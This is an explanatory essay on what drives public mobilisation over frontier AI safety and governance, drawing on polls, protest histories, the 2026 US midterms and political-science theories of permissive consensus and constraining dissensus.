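# What drives public mobilisation over frontier AI safety and governance

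## Opinion, attention and action: the background

Public mobilisation over frontier AI means people acting politically on their opinions about the most powerful AI systems, by voting on the issue, signing petitions or letters, donating, joining groups, lobbying or protesting. Pollsters have found widespread worry about AI and support for regulating it since at least 2022. Action on a significant scale came much later, mostly in 2026 and most visibly in the United States.

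Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing prose, programming and answering exam questions, whereas older AI systems usually did one. Protesters march to the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and sometimes to those of Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

### Safety, governance and the people who campaign

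Specialists use "AI safety" to mean the work of preventing severe harm from these models. Criminals might use a model to break into computer networks. A model might malfunction, and in the worst case nobody could regain control of it. AI might also cause harm across society, such as a sudden loss of jobs. Existential risk, the extreme case, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

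Voters use the word "safety" more loosely. In The New Republic's *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, a candidate for Congress describes planning to avoid the subject of AI for the first few months of the campaign, but it came up at every event in the first week. Parents asked about addiction and self-harm in their children and about scams aimed at their ageing parents. A 73-year-old watermelon grower brought up "rogue bots" that might kill everyone. So a poll question about AI safety covers several worries, and an answer to it is weak evidence about any one of them.

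Governance covers the laws, regulators, international agreements and company rules that steer how firms build and release models. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) still provides a usable list of what campaigners want from governance. It calls for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, outside audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

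Civil society means organised people outside government and business. On AI it includes specialist campaign groups, such as PauseAI and Pull the Plug, and a much larger number of organisations formed for other purposes. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of principles for keeping humans in charge of AI, has endorsements from the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the parents' group Parents RISE!, as well as PauseAI. In April 2026 Liz Shuler, president of the union federation AFL-CIO, called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous", according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). Pope Leo XIV published a 43,000-word text on AI, which Birnbaum and Allison, in *Data centres to deepfakes*, described as a plea to keep it from dominating humanity. Civil society also includes local residents,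 especially those who oppose data centres, the buildings full of servers on which AI models run. An endorsement by a union or church leader shows the leadership's position but is poor evidence that the members are doing anything.

### Attitude, salience and mobilisation

Commentators often run together what people think, how much it matters to them and what they do.

An attitude is what a person thinks about an issue. Public attitudes to AI are fairly clear. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, reviewed surveys from the United States and Britain and found more concern than optimism in both. In August 2023, 52% of American adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 38% the previous December. In September 2023, 60% of British respondents thought their government was doing too little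 to regulate AI, while 3% thought it was doing too much.

Salience, or how much an issue matters to people when they think about politics, is hard to measure. The political scientists Alexander Kustov and James Dennison describe the usual methods in Good Authority (2024). Pollsters can ask an open question about the most important problem facing the country, but respondents may name whatever they think other people care about, or whatever is going worst. Pollsters can also ask how important an issue is to the respondent personally, but respondents can then call every issue very important. Asking them to rank issues avoids this but makes questionnaires longer. In *A review of public issue salience* (2019), Dennison called the concept itself underspecified and at times contradictory.

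How much AI seems to matter to voters depends partly on how the question is asked. In exit polls for the US congressional midterms of November 2026, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a decisive or central factor in their choice, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli account of reporting by Politico. Yet the cost of living, immigration and foreign policy all mattered more to voters, according to Cubaperiodistas' *El populismo contra la inteligencia artificial en EEUU* (2026), a summary of an analysis by the journalist Garrison Lovely. Both can be true, because a voter can call AI central to the decision and still rank the cost of living above it. Questions that don't ask voters to rank issues tend to produce figures like the 56%.

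People seem more likely to act on the issues most important to them personally than on those they call most important for the country. *The origins of policy issue salience* (Miller, Krosnick and Fabrigar, 2005) compared the two using eight studies and found that personal importance was much more strongly linked to behaviour, although politicians appear to respond to national importance.

Mobilisation refers to what people do, such as contacting officials, joining protests and giving money. Kustov and Dennison point out in Good Authority that people who care deeply about an issue are more likely to take these actions, and that small groups of such people, which political scientists call issue publics, can beat a majority. Most Americans support gun control in polls, but a smaller and more motivated group of voters keeps blocking it. AI regulation could be blocked in the same way despite majority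 support.

Opinion, attention and action do not follow from one another. Someone may fear AI but rank it below many other public problems, while someone with no view on superintelligence may spend an evening every week campaigning against a data centre because of its noise.

### What people can do, from cheap to costly

Political acts differ in how much time and money they take and how much career or legal risk they carry. The entries below are in rough order of these demands, and each includes a case from AI.

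- Answering a poll takes minutes and commits nobody to anything. In polling on the Pro-Human principles, 83% of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, as reported by Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, a press release from the Future of Life Institute.
- Signing puts a name on record. The Future of Life Institute has collected 134,015 signatures on its 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.
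- Voting costs an hour or so, though in a normal election one vote has to serve for every issue at once. A local ballot measure removes that problem, and in November 2026 more than 30 localities adopted limits on data centres, by the count in Cubaperiodistas.
- Questioning a politician in public takes an evening and some nerve. At one town hall in Pittsylvania County, Virginia, a third of the questions were about AI, and more than half if one includes data centres, the candidate wrote in The New Republic.
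- Donating costs whatever the donor chooses. Groups that favour regulation spent $44.4 million on the midterms, ynet reported. Anthropic had given about $40 million to organisations tied to one of their networks, so the total says little about giving by ordinary people.
- Marching takes most of a day. PauseAI's British branch brought roughly 1,000 people onto the streets of London on 21 November 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026).
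- Striking costs wages. Hollywood's writers and actors walked out in 2023 over pay and also over AI-written scripts and digital replicas of performers, a case that Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* treats as an early spark of resistance.
- Resigning can cost a career. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left the whole industry in September 2026, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.
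- Direct action risks arrest or health. Students occupied the lobby of OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington on 10 August 2026, and police arrested 13 of them by the organisers' count, which comes from Common Dreams' *Stop Stealing Our Future* (2026). In 2025 the activist Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind in London.

Actions that demand more sacrifice are not necessarily more effective. A local vote takes little effort and can stop a building. After the hunger strike, Trazzi went on to lead the group Stop the AI Race, but by July 2026 the companies had not directly answered its demands, according to Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026). A few people have turned to violence, including throwing petrol bombs at the homes of chief executives, which Entrepreneur's *Americans Are Furiously Rebelling Against AI* (2026) lists among the signs of the backlash.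 The campaign groups reject violence, and PauseAI forbids its members any illegal activity, even if it is peaceful, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

### How an issue becomes political

An issue becomes politicised as it gains public attention, draws in more actors and divides them. These changes need not happen at the same time. In early 2026, AI was getting plenty of attention and drawing in more actors, but party supporters had barely begun to divide over it. According to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026), 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI.

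Elites are people whose public statements or decisions carry unusual weight, such as politicians, company heads, leading scientists and prominent commentators. An elite cue is a signal from a trusted public figure or party that people use to form an opinion without studying the issue. Steve Bannon, the right-wing broadcaster, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama, both endorsed the Pro-Human declaration, giving their very different audiences the same cue.

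Framing is presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out. Two London marches within a fortnight framed AI differently. In November 2026, marchers quoted in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* talked about human extinction and demanded a pause. On 5 December, Pull the Plug marched through the city behind banners about "dirty data centres".

### From the open letters of 2023 to the midterms of 2026

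The public argument over frontier AI took its present shape with two open letters. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the first on 22 March 2023. Its signers asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. The letter has 31,810 signatures, including that of Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, according to an agency report in Dawn.

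On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023) lists the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The company heads' support made some people suspicious, and the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The statement contained no demand or deadline, which probably made it easier for the head of an AI company to sign. Neither the statement nor the pause letter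 gave ordinary readers much to do, beyond adding their names to the letter.

The labs did not pause, and protest stayed small for a long time. By May 2024 people had demonstrated for a pause in thirteen countries, according to Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*. A PauseAI protest in London in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen. That July the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a clause that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, and in August investors and executives from the industry launched Leading the Future, a campaign fund with $100 million. In November 2025 Democrats won wherever they campaigned on limits to AI, according to Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. About 300 people marched in London in February 2026, according to Transformer's *Scream if you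 want to move slower!*, and nearly 200 in San Francisco in March. That month an analyst told GZERO Media that AI would be only "background music" in the midterms. In the spring, graduates in Arizona booed Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, for bringing up AI in a commencement speech. A second San Francisco march, in July, drew about 400 people according to Financial Express, or just over 200 according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices*. Another in September, days after Coxon's resignation, drew only dozens, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). In the election campaign, by contrast, Democrats aired 659 advertisements mentioning data centres in the 2026 cycle, after airing none between 2020 and 2024, ynet reported. By October, ahead of the midterms on 3 November, both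 parties were accusing each other of serving the AI industry, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech Has Become the 'Ubiquitous Villain' of the 2026 Midterms* (2026).

It is unclear why wide concern about AI led to little action for so long and then to a surge. A lack of support for regulation cannot explain the quiet years. In October 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, 71% of respondents worldwide already rejected the idea that AI needs no regulation, as Dreksler and colleagues report. Opinion hardened in early 2026, at a speed pollsters called unprecedented, according to Entrepreneur, and that may explain part of the surge. It does not explain why the surge went into opposing data centres more than into street protest. Local opponents had already blocked or delayed 48 data-centre projects in 2025, before opinion hardened, and street protests over AI stayed fairly small even afterwards.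 Nearly 200 people marched on the San Francisco labs in March 2026. That same month, organisers counted at least 8 million people at the "No Kings" protests against President Trump, according to Mountain Media News' *No Kings day rallies roll out across the US*.

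## Permissive consensus and constraining dissensus

For decades, European voters left European integration to their leaders, but in the 1990s they began to get in the way. Political scientists call the earlier condition a permissive consensus, in which the public pays little attention and leaders are free to decide, and the later one a constraining dissensus, in which an attentive and divided public limits what leaders can decide. These concepts fit AI less well than they first appear to, mostly because the European public was fairly content with what its leaders were doing. They are still relevant because they describe how a dormant issue becomes active.

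### From Key to Hooghe and Marks

The American political scientist V. O. Key used "permissive consensus" in *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961) to mean opinion that allows a government to act without obliging it to. Under such a consensus, a majority can favour a measure for years without getting it.

In 1970 Leon Lindberg and Stuart Scheingold applied the term to European integration, the gradual transfer of powers from national governments to shared European institutions. *Understanding political contestation in the EU* (Marks and Steenbergen, 2002) describes the accompanying view of Europe, in which government elites made the policy, disagreements arose between countries and hardly ever within them, and integration had little to do with domestic ideological arguments. Governments almost never asked voters for their approval, but they could count on "a basic level of unexpressed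 support", as the website openDemocracy puts it. Lindberg and Scheingold's public therefore vaguely approved of the direction of policy, whereas Key's definition requires only a public that won't insist.

Lindberg and other neofunctionalists expected integration to become controversial eventually, and thought the controversy would advance integration. Philippe Schmitter argued in 1969 that joint decisions would become more controversial, a wider audience would take an interest, and people would eventually shift some of their loyalty to the new European centre. *The Neofunctionalists Were (almost) Right* (Hooghe and Marks 2005) finds that the controversy grew and the audience widened, but public support did not rise after the early 1990s, and in some countries it fell. Elites had always been keener on integration than the public, and this became dangerous for them as governments put European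 questions to referendums, 28 of them in 17 member and candidate countries by 2005. The permissive consensus had become nearly its opposite, which Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks called a constraining dissensus.

The fullest statement of the theory is Hooghe and Marks (2009), *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration*. Earlier theorists mostly assumed that governments share powers because doing so is efficient. Hooghe and Marks argue that people judge these arrangements by whether they work well, who gains from them, and whether they threaten the community people feel they belong to. They claim that elections and referendums had politicised integration, that the preferences of voters and parties had therefore become decisive, and that identity shaped the dispute more than economists would expect. They call the theory "postfunctionalist" because they doubt that politics will produce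 the most efficient arrangement.

### How leaders lose their room to decide

The process starts with a problem that governments cannot solve under existing arrangements, and a solution that touches people's daily lives or their sense of who they are. According to Hooghe and Marks, identity matters most when the economic effects are hard to work out, the effects on the community are plain, the debate takes place in public, and mass organisations conduct it instead of specialised interest groups. If people can't tell whether a policy will make them richer or poorer, they have little to go on except which side they belong to. During the euro crisis that followed the 2008 financial crash, few German households could have calculated what a Greek bankruptcy would cost them, but anyone could understand a headline about Germans paying for Greeks.

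The dispute then has to move beyond the civil servants and interest groups with whom governments normally settle such things and into mass politics, meaning elections, news media, parties and social movements. *Grand theories of European integration in the twenty-first century* (Hooghe and Marks, 2019) says that this depends partly on the stakes but more on whether the opponents can politicise an issue that would otherwise stay with elites. This matters for AI because it implies that an issue can be enormously important and still stay out of public debate because nobody capable of bringing it into mass politics has done so.

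Political parties usually bring a new issue into mass politics, but they can decline to. An established party has built its positions, alliances and voter loyalties on older disputes, usually about taxes and welfare. If its supporters disagree about the new issue, its leaders have good reason to avoid it. A small party outside government has less to lose. In the euro crisis, radical nationalist parties took up the issue with the help of tabloid newspapers and presented it as a contest among nations and a fight against Brussels. Social democratic parties that held power in the early years of the crisis did badly out of it.

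Once parties are competing over the issue, leaders have to consider how voters will react to what they negotiate. The World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the Obama administration all advised northern European governments to rebalance trade within the eurozone by spending more at home. Those governments were reluctant because they knew their voters would object. A fiscal union, in which countries would share taxes and spending, was out of the question. Leaders then treated the crisis as a technical matter and left much of it to unelected bodies, above all the European Central Bank, whose president promised in 2012 to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Hooghe and Marks judge that the eventual measures were partial, late and worse for everyone than what leaders could have agreed.

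So a constrained leader sometimes moves the decision somewhere voters cannot easily influence it, instead of doing what the public wants or doing nothing.

### Measuring politicisation

"Politicised" is a loose word, and the political scientists Edgar Grande and Swen Hutter have tried to put a number on it. They combine salience, actor expansion and polarisation:

politicisation = salience × (actor expansion + polarisation)

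The data come from newspaper coverage. Salience is roughly the share of political coverage that concerns the issue. Actor expansion is the share of the argument that comes from people outside government, such as opposition parties, unions and protest groups. Polarisation rises as the participants split into evenly matched camps for and against. The table uses invented numbers to apply the formula to two issues, with each ingredient on a scale from 0 to 1.

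| Issue | Salience | Actor expansion | Polarisation | Politicisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit standards for AI models | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016 |
| Tax breaks for data centres, during an election | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 × 1.30 = 0.26 |

The tax-break issue scores about sixteen times as high as the audit-standards issue, although the experts arguing over audit standards are nearly as polarised as the politicians arguing over tax breaks. Most of the difference comes from salience, which multiplies the other factors, so an issue that gets very little attention scores low however divided people are over it. If the audit experts became completely polarised, their issue's score would rise only to 0.024, whereas ten times the coverage, with nothing else changed, would raise it to 0.16.

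A drawback of adding the other two ingredients together is that a fairly high score can mean either a bitter dispute or a large crowd of people who all want the same thing. If everyone in the data-centre debate agreed, polarisation would fall to zero, but the score would still be 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, nearly half what it was. These two situations should have very different political effects, so for AI it is safer to look at the ingredients separately.

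Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, use the same components without the calculation, and conclude that AI "appears to be a thoroughly politicised issue" since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. This seems premature for the public. Their evidence is 31 English-language texts by prominent technology commentators, mostly from the following year, and includes nothing from voters or parties. Of these texts, 13 were enthusiastic about AI and 10 deeply negative. Because they were chosen to represent different positions, they show what the camps were saying but not how divided the wider debate was.

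Their main argument is that enthusiasts and pessimists alike tend to write about AI as if it acted by itself, which hides the people who build it, and to make assumptions about the future that leave little room for democratic intervention. If so, debate about AI could be loud and polarised among elites while most people only watched, with little actor expansion. People who regard the outcome as settled have less reason to object to anyone's decisions, whatever they think of the outcome.

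### Doubts about the theory

Hurrelmann (2007) argued in *European Democracy, the 'Permissive Consensus' and the Collapse of the EU Constitution* that the term "permissive consensus" still described public support for the EU quite adequately, even after French and Dutch voters rejected the proposed constitution in 2005. Many observers had seen those votes as the end of that consensus. If Hurrelmann was right, a lost referendum is weak evidence that the public has become generally attentive, since voters can turn out against a single proposal and then go back to ignoring the subject.

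Others accept that voters were angry but question what they were angry about. *Rejoinder to Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks* (2009) is Hanspeter Kriesi's published comment on the 2009 article. In his own research, including a 2006 comparison of six European countries written with five colleagues, Kriesi describes the underlying conflict as one between the winners and losers of globalisation, who fight about Europe among several other things. This amends Hooghe and Marks's account more than it rebuts it, and they cite the 2006 comparison to support their own claim that integration has helped to open a lasting cultural divide.

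Jones (2019), in *Two Models for the Politicization of European Integration*, separates two easily confused explanations for opposition to integration. In the postfunctionalist account, people oppose integration because it threatens their identity. In the anti-establishment account, which Jones takes from Stefano Bartolini and Peter Mair, voters turn against a political class that offers them no real choice, and their hostility extends to Europe by association. Both can apply in one country, and Jones uses three decades of Italian politics to examine which predominates. Opposition to AI can be ambiguous in the same way. A resident who votes against a data centre may object to AI, or to a county board that negotiated with a technology company in private.

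Andrew Moravcsik made a more damaging criticism in 2018, arguing that popular opposition to Europe has "little effect" on policy. Moravcsik did most to develop liberal intergovernmentalism, a theory in which governments bargain over Europe chiefly on behalf of economic interests, especially powerful producers. In his view, populists rarely win and soon moderate when they do, while governments use nationalist rhetoric but continue much as before.

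Hooghe and Marks (2019) reply in *Is liberal intergovernmentalism regressive?* that 22 referendums had politicised European reform over 25 years, and that governments had lost 11 of them. The average vote share of mainstream parties in western Europe fell from 72.5% in the late 1990s to 54.5% in 2018. By then populist nationalists had at least 10% of the vote in 15 of the 28 member states, and within a decade they had entered, supported or brought down governments in eight countries.

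Most of these figures measure votes, however, and Moravcsik's claim of little effect was about policy. A nationalist party can double its vote without changing any European law. The lost referendums are better evidence against his claim, because a government that loses one usually has to renegotiate something or give it up, and Brexit is stronger evidence still. Moravcsik thought Britain had two viable options, to reverse course or to leave in name while keeping its policies as close as possible to the old ones. Britain instead made a large change in policy by leaving the single market and the customs union at the end of 2020.

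Hooghe and Marks also complain, there and in LSE's *What the rise of radical nationalism tells us about the debate* (2019), that Moravcsik now includes public opinion and party politics in liberal intergovernmentalism. A theory that broad can fit almost any result. But they concede in their survey of the grand theories that all the main schools, including their own, are hard to falsify decisively, and they do not claim to predict particular events. Even with Brexit, they say they anticipated only the tensions that could lead to it.

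New intergovernmentalism, a rival school, agrees that the public turned against European integration but denies that this stopped it. Since the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which created the EU, governing parties have mostly got round public opposition. In Germany, the anti-euro party Alternative für Deutschland won 94 seats in 2017, but the following June Angela Merkel still agreed to strengthen the eurozone's bailout fund and its banking union. In the Netherlands, the prime minister Mark Rutte sounded more defensive about Europe after a strong showing by Geert Wilders's party, but he went on supporting much the same policies. Viktor Orbán of Hungary, one of the EU's loudest critics, signed its treaty on budget discipline in 2012. When governments did worry about their voters, they tended to set up new bodies under their own control, such as the bailout fund, rather than give more powers to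 the European Commission. New intergovernmentalists call the result a destructive dissensus, because each workaround widens the gap between leaders and voters and makes a sudden rupture more likely.

The two camps are largely arguing about the same events. Hooghe and Marks cite the failure to create a fiscal union, while their critics cite the creation of a bailout fund and a banking union. I don't think the record shows which side is right, because nobody can observe what leaders would have done if the public had been quiet.

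The safest conclusion is that public opposition in Europe closed off some options, changed how leaders talked, and often changed which institution made the decision.

### What is different about AI

In a note to *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration*, Hooghe and Marks see no compelling reason why the pattern should hold only in Europe. AI is a harder test of it than the cases they probably had in mind.

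The biggest difference is that inattentive Europeans mildly approved of integration, whereas majorities in survey after survey wanted more AI regulation than they got. Their inattention therefore permitted policies that they did not favour. The public was permissive about AI policy, but "consensus" is mostly the wrong word, at least if it means agreement with what leaders were doing. Key's original definition fits better. Politicians could have regulated AI strictly without much risk from voters, but few voters would have punished them for not doing so.

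The public already disagrees with existing AI policy, so it could become an obstacle without changing its mind. Attention alone could be enough, which suggests that the shift from permissive consensus to constraining dissensus could happen much faster for AI than it did for European integration.

The European theory is about ministers who face elections, whereas voters cannot remove the heads of AI companies, who decide what to train and when to release it. Public pressure has to reach these executives indirectly, through means such as legislation, building permits or customers' refusal to buy. Voters could therefore constrain politicians quite severely and barely affect the companies.

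The conditions under which identity matters apply unevenly to AI. Most people find the economic effects of AI hard to work out. The effects on a community are plain when a company wants to build a data centre next to it, or when actors see digital copies of themselves. They are much less plain when the danger is human extinction, because it threatens everyone and there is no particular group to defend. If the theory is right, local and occupational disputes should reach mass politics before disputes about losing control of AI. That is roughly what happened, although it is easy to make a theory fit after the event. National identity may help AI companies if voters come to see AI as a race against China.

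### What each condition predicts

| | Permissive consensus | Constraining dissensus |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | They hold opinions on AI but seldom vote on them | Enough of them vote on AI to worry candidates |
| Participants | Companies, officials and specialist groups do most of the arguing | Unions, churches, residents and other mass organisations join in |
| Parties | They avoid AI or treat it as a technical matter | They take opposing positions, and their supporters follow |
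| Policy | It can change a lot while public opinion stays the same | Leaders drop or delay plans that they had wanted |
| Venue | Leaders decide through ordinary channels, with little scrutiny | Leaders move decisions to agencies, courts or private agreements |

Public division can hinder people who want strict rules on frontier AI, because passing new rules normally takes some agreement. A divided public can block a data centre or a law that shields companies from regulation, but it can equally block a licensing system for powerful models if one party comes to regard licensing as the other party's idea.

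The public could also be attentive and mostly agree, a possibility that neither term covers. This might be called a constraining consensus. Leaders would then lose only the freedom to be lenient with AI companies, and parties would compete to look tougher on those companies instead of taking opposite sides. Some evidence points this way. Republicans and Democrats were almost equally concerned about AI in early 2026, and that autumn each party accused the other of serving the industry. If the two parties' supporters begin to disagree about what to do about AI, constraining dissensus would be the better description.

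If Moravcsik and the new intergovernmentalists are right, rising attention should change speeches more than decisions. Politicians would denounce AI companies in campaigns but continue to help them build. Evidence that a leader gave up something valuable would therefore test this view much better than evidence of tougher language.

Permissive consensus may hold on some AI issues and constraining dissensus on others. Data centres could be heavily politicised while officials and companies settle the rules for testing models among themselves, in line with the invented scores above. The timing also makes it difficult to isolate the effect of attention on policy, because opinion hardened in early 2026 as attention rose.

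The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws fits neither permissive consensus nor constraining dissensus well. AI was not yet a major campaign issue, so a permissive consensus should have left senators free to keep the ban, and such a lopsided vote does not suggest a divided public. Senators may have been anticipating the reaction of voters who had not yet mobilised. It is also possible that other elites, such as state officials who stood to lose their powers, defeated the ban with little help from the public.

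## What the public thinks about frontier AI

Most people want AI regulated, put safety ahead of innovation, and tell pollsters that AI could threaten humanity. It is less clear how firmly they hold these views, and the published percentages depend heavily on how pollsters ask the question.

### Choosing between imaginary rules

The most careful multi-country evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first asked how strongly people agreed that AI requires regulation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average answer was 5.3, a little above "somewhat agree", and every country's average was above the midpoint.

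People can agree that AI requires regulation without giving anything up, so the researchers also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between made-up options that differ in several randomly assigned features. Respondents chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation. Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. For example, a respondent might have to choose between a national safety proposal from technology firms and an international innovation proposal from governments. Each respondent made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, after reading about its benefits and risks in that field.

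Because each proposal's features are assigned at random, safety proposals are no more likely than innovation proposals to come from governments or to apply internationally. Across 256,302 proposals these other features balance out, so any difference in how often people choose safety proposals rather than innovation proposals shows the effect of safety itself.

Respondents chose safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, or roughly 56% of the time against 44%. This understates how often they preferred safety when offered a choice between the two, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim. The figures imply that when the aims differed, respondents chose safety about 61% of the time and innovation about 39%, a clear preference for safety.

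The other preferences were much weaker. People favoured government over technology firms, and international over national rules, by about 3 points each. They had no clear preference between government and firms on workplace AI, and their preference for international rules was strongest on warfare.

Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 to 7. Even the least popular combination, national rules made by technology firms to promote innovation, averaged about 4.5, slightly above the midpoint. This is close to V. O. Key's idea of permissive opinion, because people who mildly favour almost any regulation give politicians little guidance on which kind to pass.

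The preferences also varied a lot by country. The table gives each feature's effect in percentage points. An asterisk marks an effect too small to distinguish from chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4* |
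| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0* | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0* | +1.6* | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3* | +10.5 | −4.0 |

A preference for safety is the only preference shared across all the countries surveyed, and it is very weak in India and China. The two countries that lead in AI are the only two whose citizens do not favour international rules, which is discouraging for anyone hoping public pressure will produce a treaty between them. Chinese respondents agreed more than any others that AI requires regulation, but they also rated every proposal higher, so this may reflect a general tendency to give high ratings.

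People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them badly, favoured safety more strongly. Left–right ideology made almost no difference to general support for regulation or to the choices between proposals. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology by people's views on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities. However, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a German survey from 2023 and found that support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political alignment, measured by how people intended to vote. People's economic values may therefore matter less than which party they support.

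Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 who had none of these characteristics. This definition covers far more people than the elites who shape public debate. The elite respondents' preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and their preference for government was 8.6 points stronger. The comparison was exploratory and pooled all seven countries. High earners made up 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese one, but only about 13% in Germany, Britain and the United States. Because China combines a very weak preference for safety with the strongest preference for government, differences between countries could explain part of the apparent class gap.

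A more basic limitation is that the experiment covers AI at work, in policing and in war, so it may not measure views on frontier AI. Someone who wants strict rules on police use of face recognition may have no view about how OpenAI should test its next model.

### How many people fear for human survival

Questions about human survival relate more closely to frontier AI. American pollsters asked several in September and October 2026, and the results ranged from 33% to 73%.

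Most people polled say AI could endanger humanity, but fewer see a high risk of extinction or consider it likely. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, 62% of voters thought AI could put humankind's future at risk. A Politico poll, conducted by the research firm Public First on 13–15 September, found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). A third of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction in a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*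 (2026), published a few months before the Reuters article, reported that only 27% of voters considered extinction likely.

The table sets the questions side by side, as the pollsters or the press described them.

| Poll | Question, as reported | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June 2026 (Jain) | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 (The Pulse of NH) | How high the risk of human extinction is from the growth of AI | High | 33% |
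| Politico/Public First, September 2026 (Blaze Media) | How great a risk AI poses of destroying humanity | Almost certain or significant | 37% |
| | | Moderate or above | 63% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 (Reuters) | Whether AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | Yes | 62% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll) | How concerned people are that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Very concerned | 38% |
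| | | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

The results of these polls are much more alike than their headlines. Counting only the strong answers gives 27%, 33%, 37% and 38%. Including the milder answers gives 63% and 73%, similar to the 62% on the Reuters/Ipsos question, which was only about whether something could happen. Roughly a third of Americans seem seriously worried about extinction, and about another third seem to think it is possible without being greatly alarmed.

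Polls that ask what "could" happen, what is "likely" and how "concerned" people are also measure different things. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Someone who believed the chance was 10% would presumably tell Reuters/Ipsos that AI could endanger humankind and tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned, but might also tell The Argument, without contradicting themselves, that extinction was not likely. So serious worry about extinction is not limited to the 27% who call it likely.

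Results also change when people choose from a list of dangers. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), conducted in August 2025, Americans picked up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war got 55%, climate change 34% and a pandemic 26%. Because respondents could pick only three, the 55% isn't comparable with the 62% from Reuters/Ipsos, and the two figures don't show that people fear AI more than nuclear war.

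People also fear other harms from AI more than extinction. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

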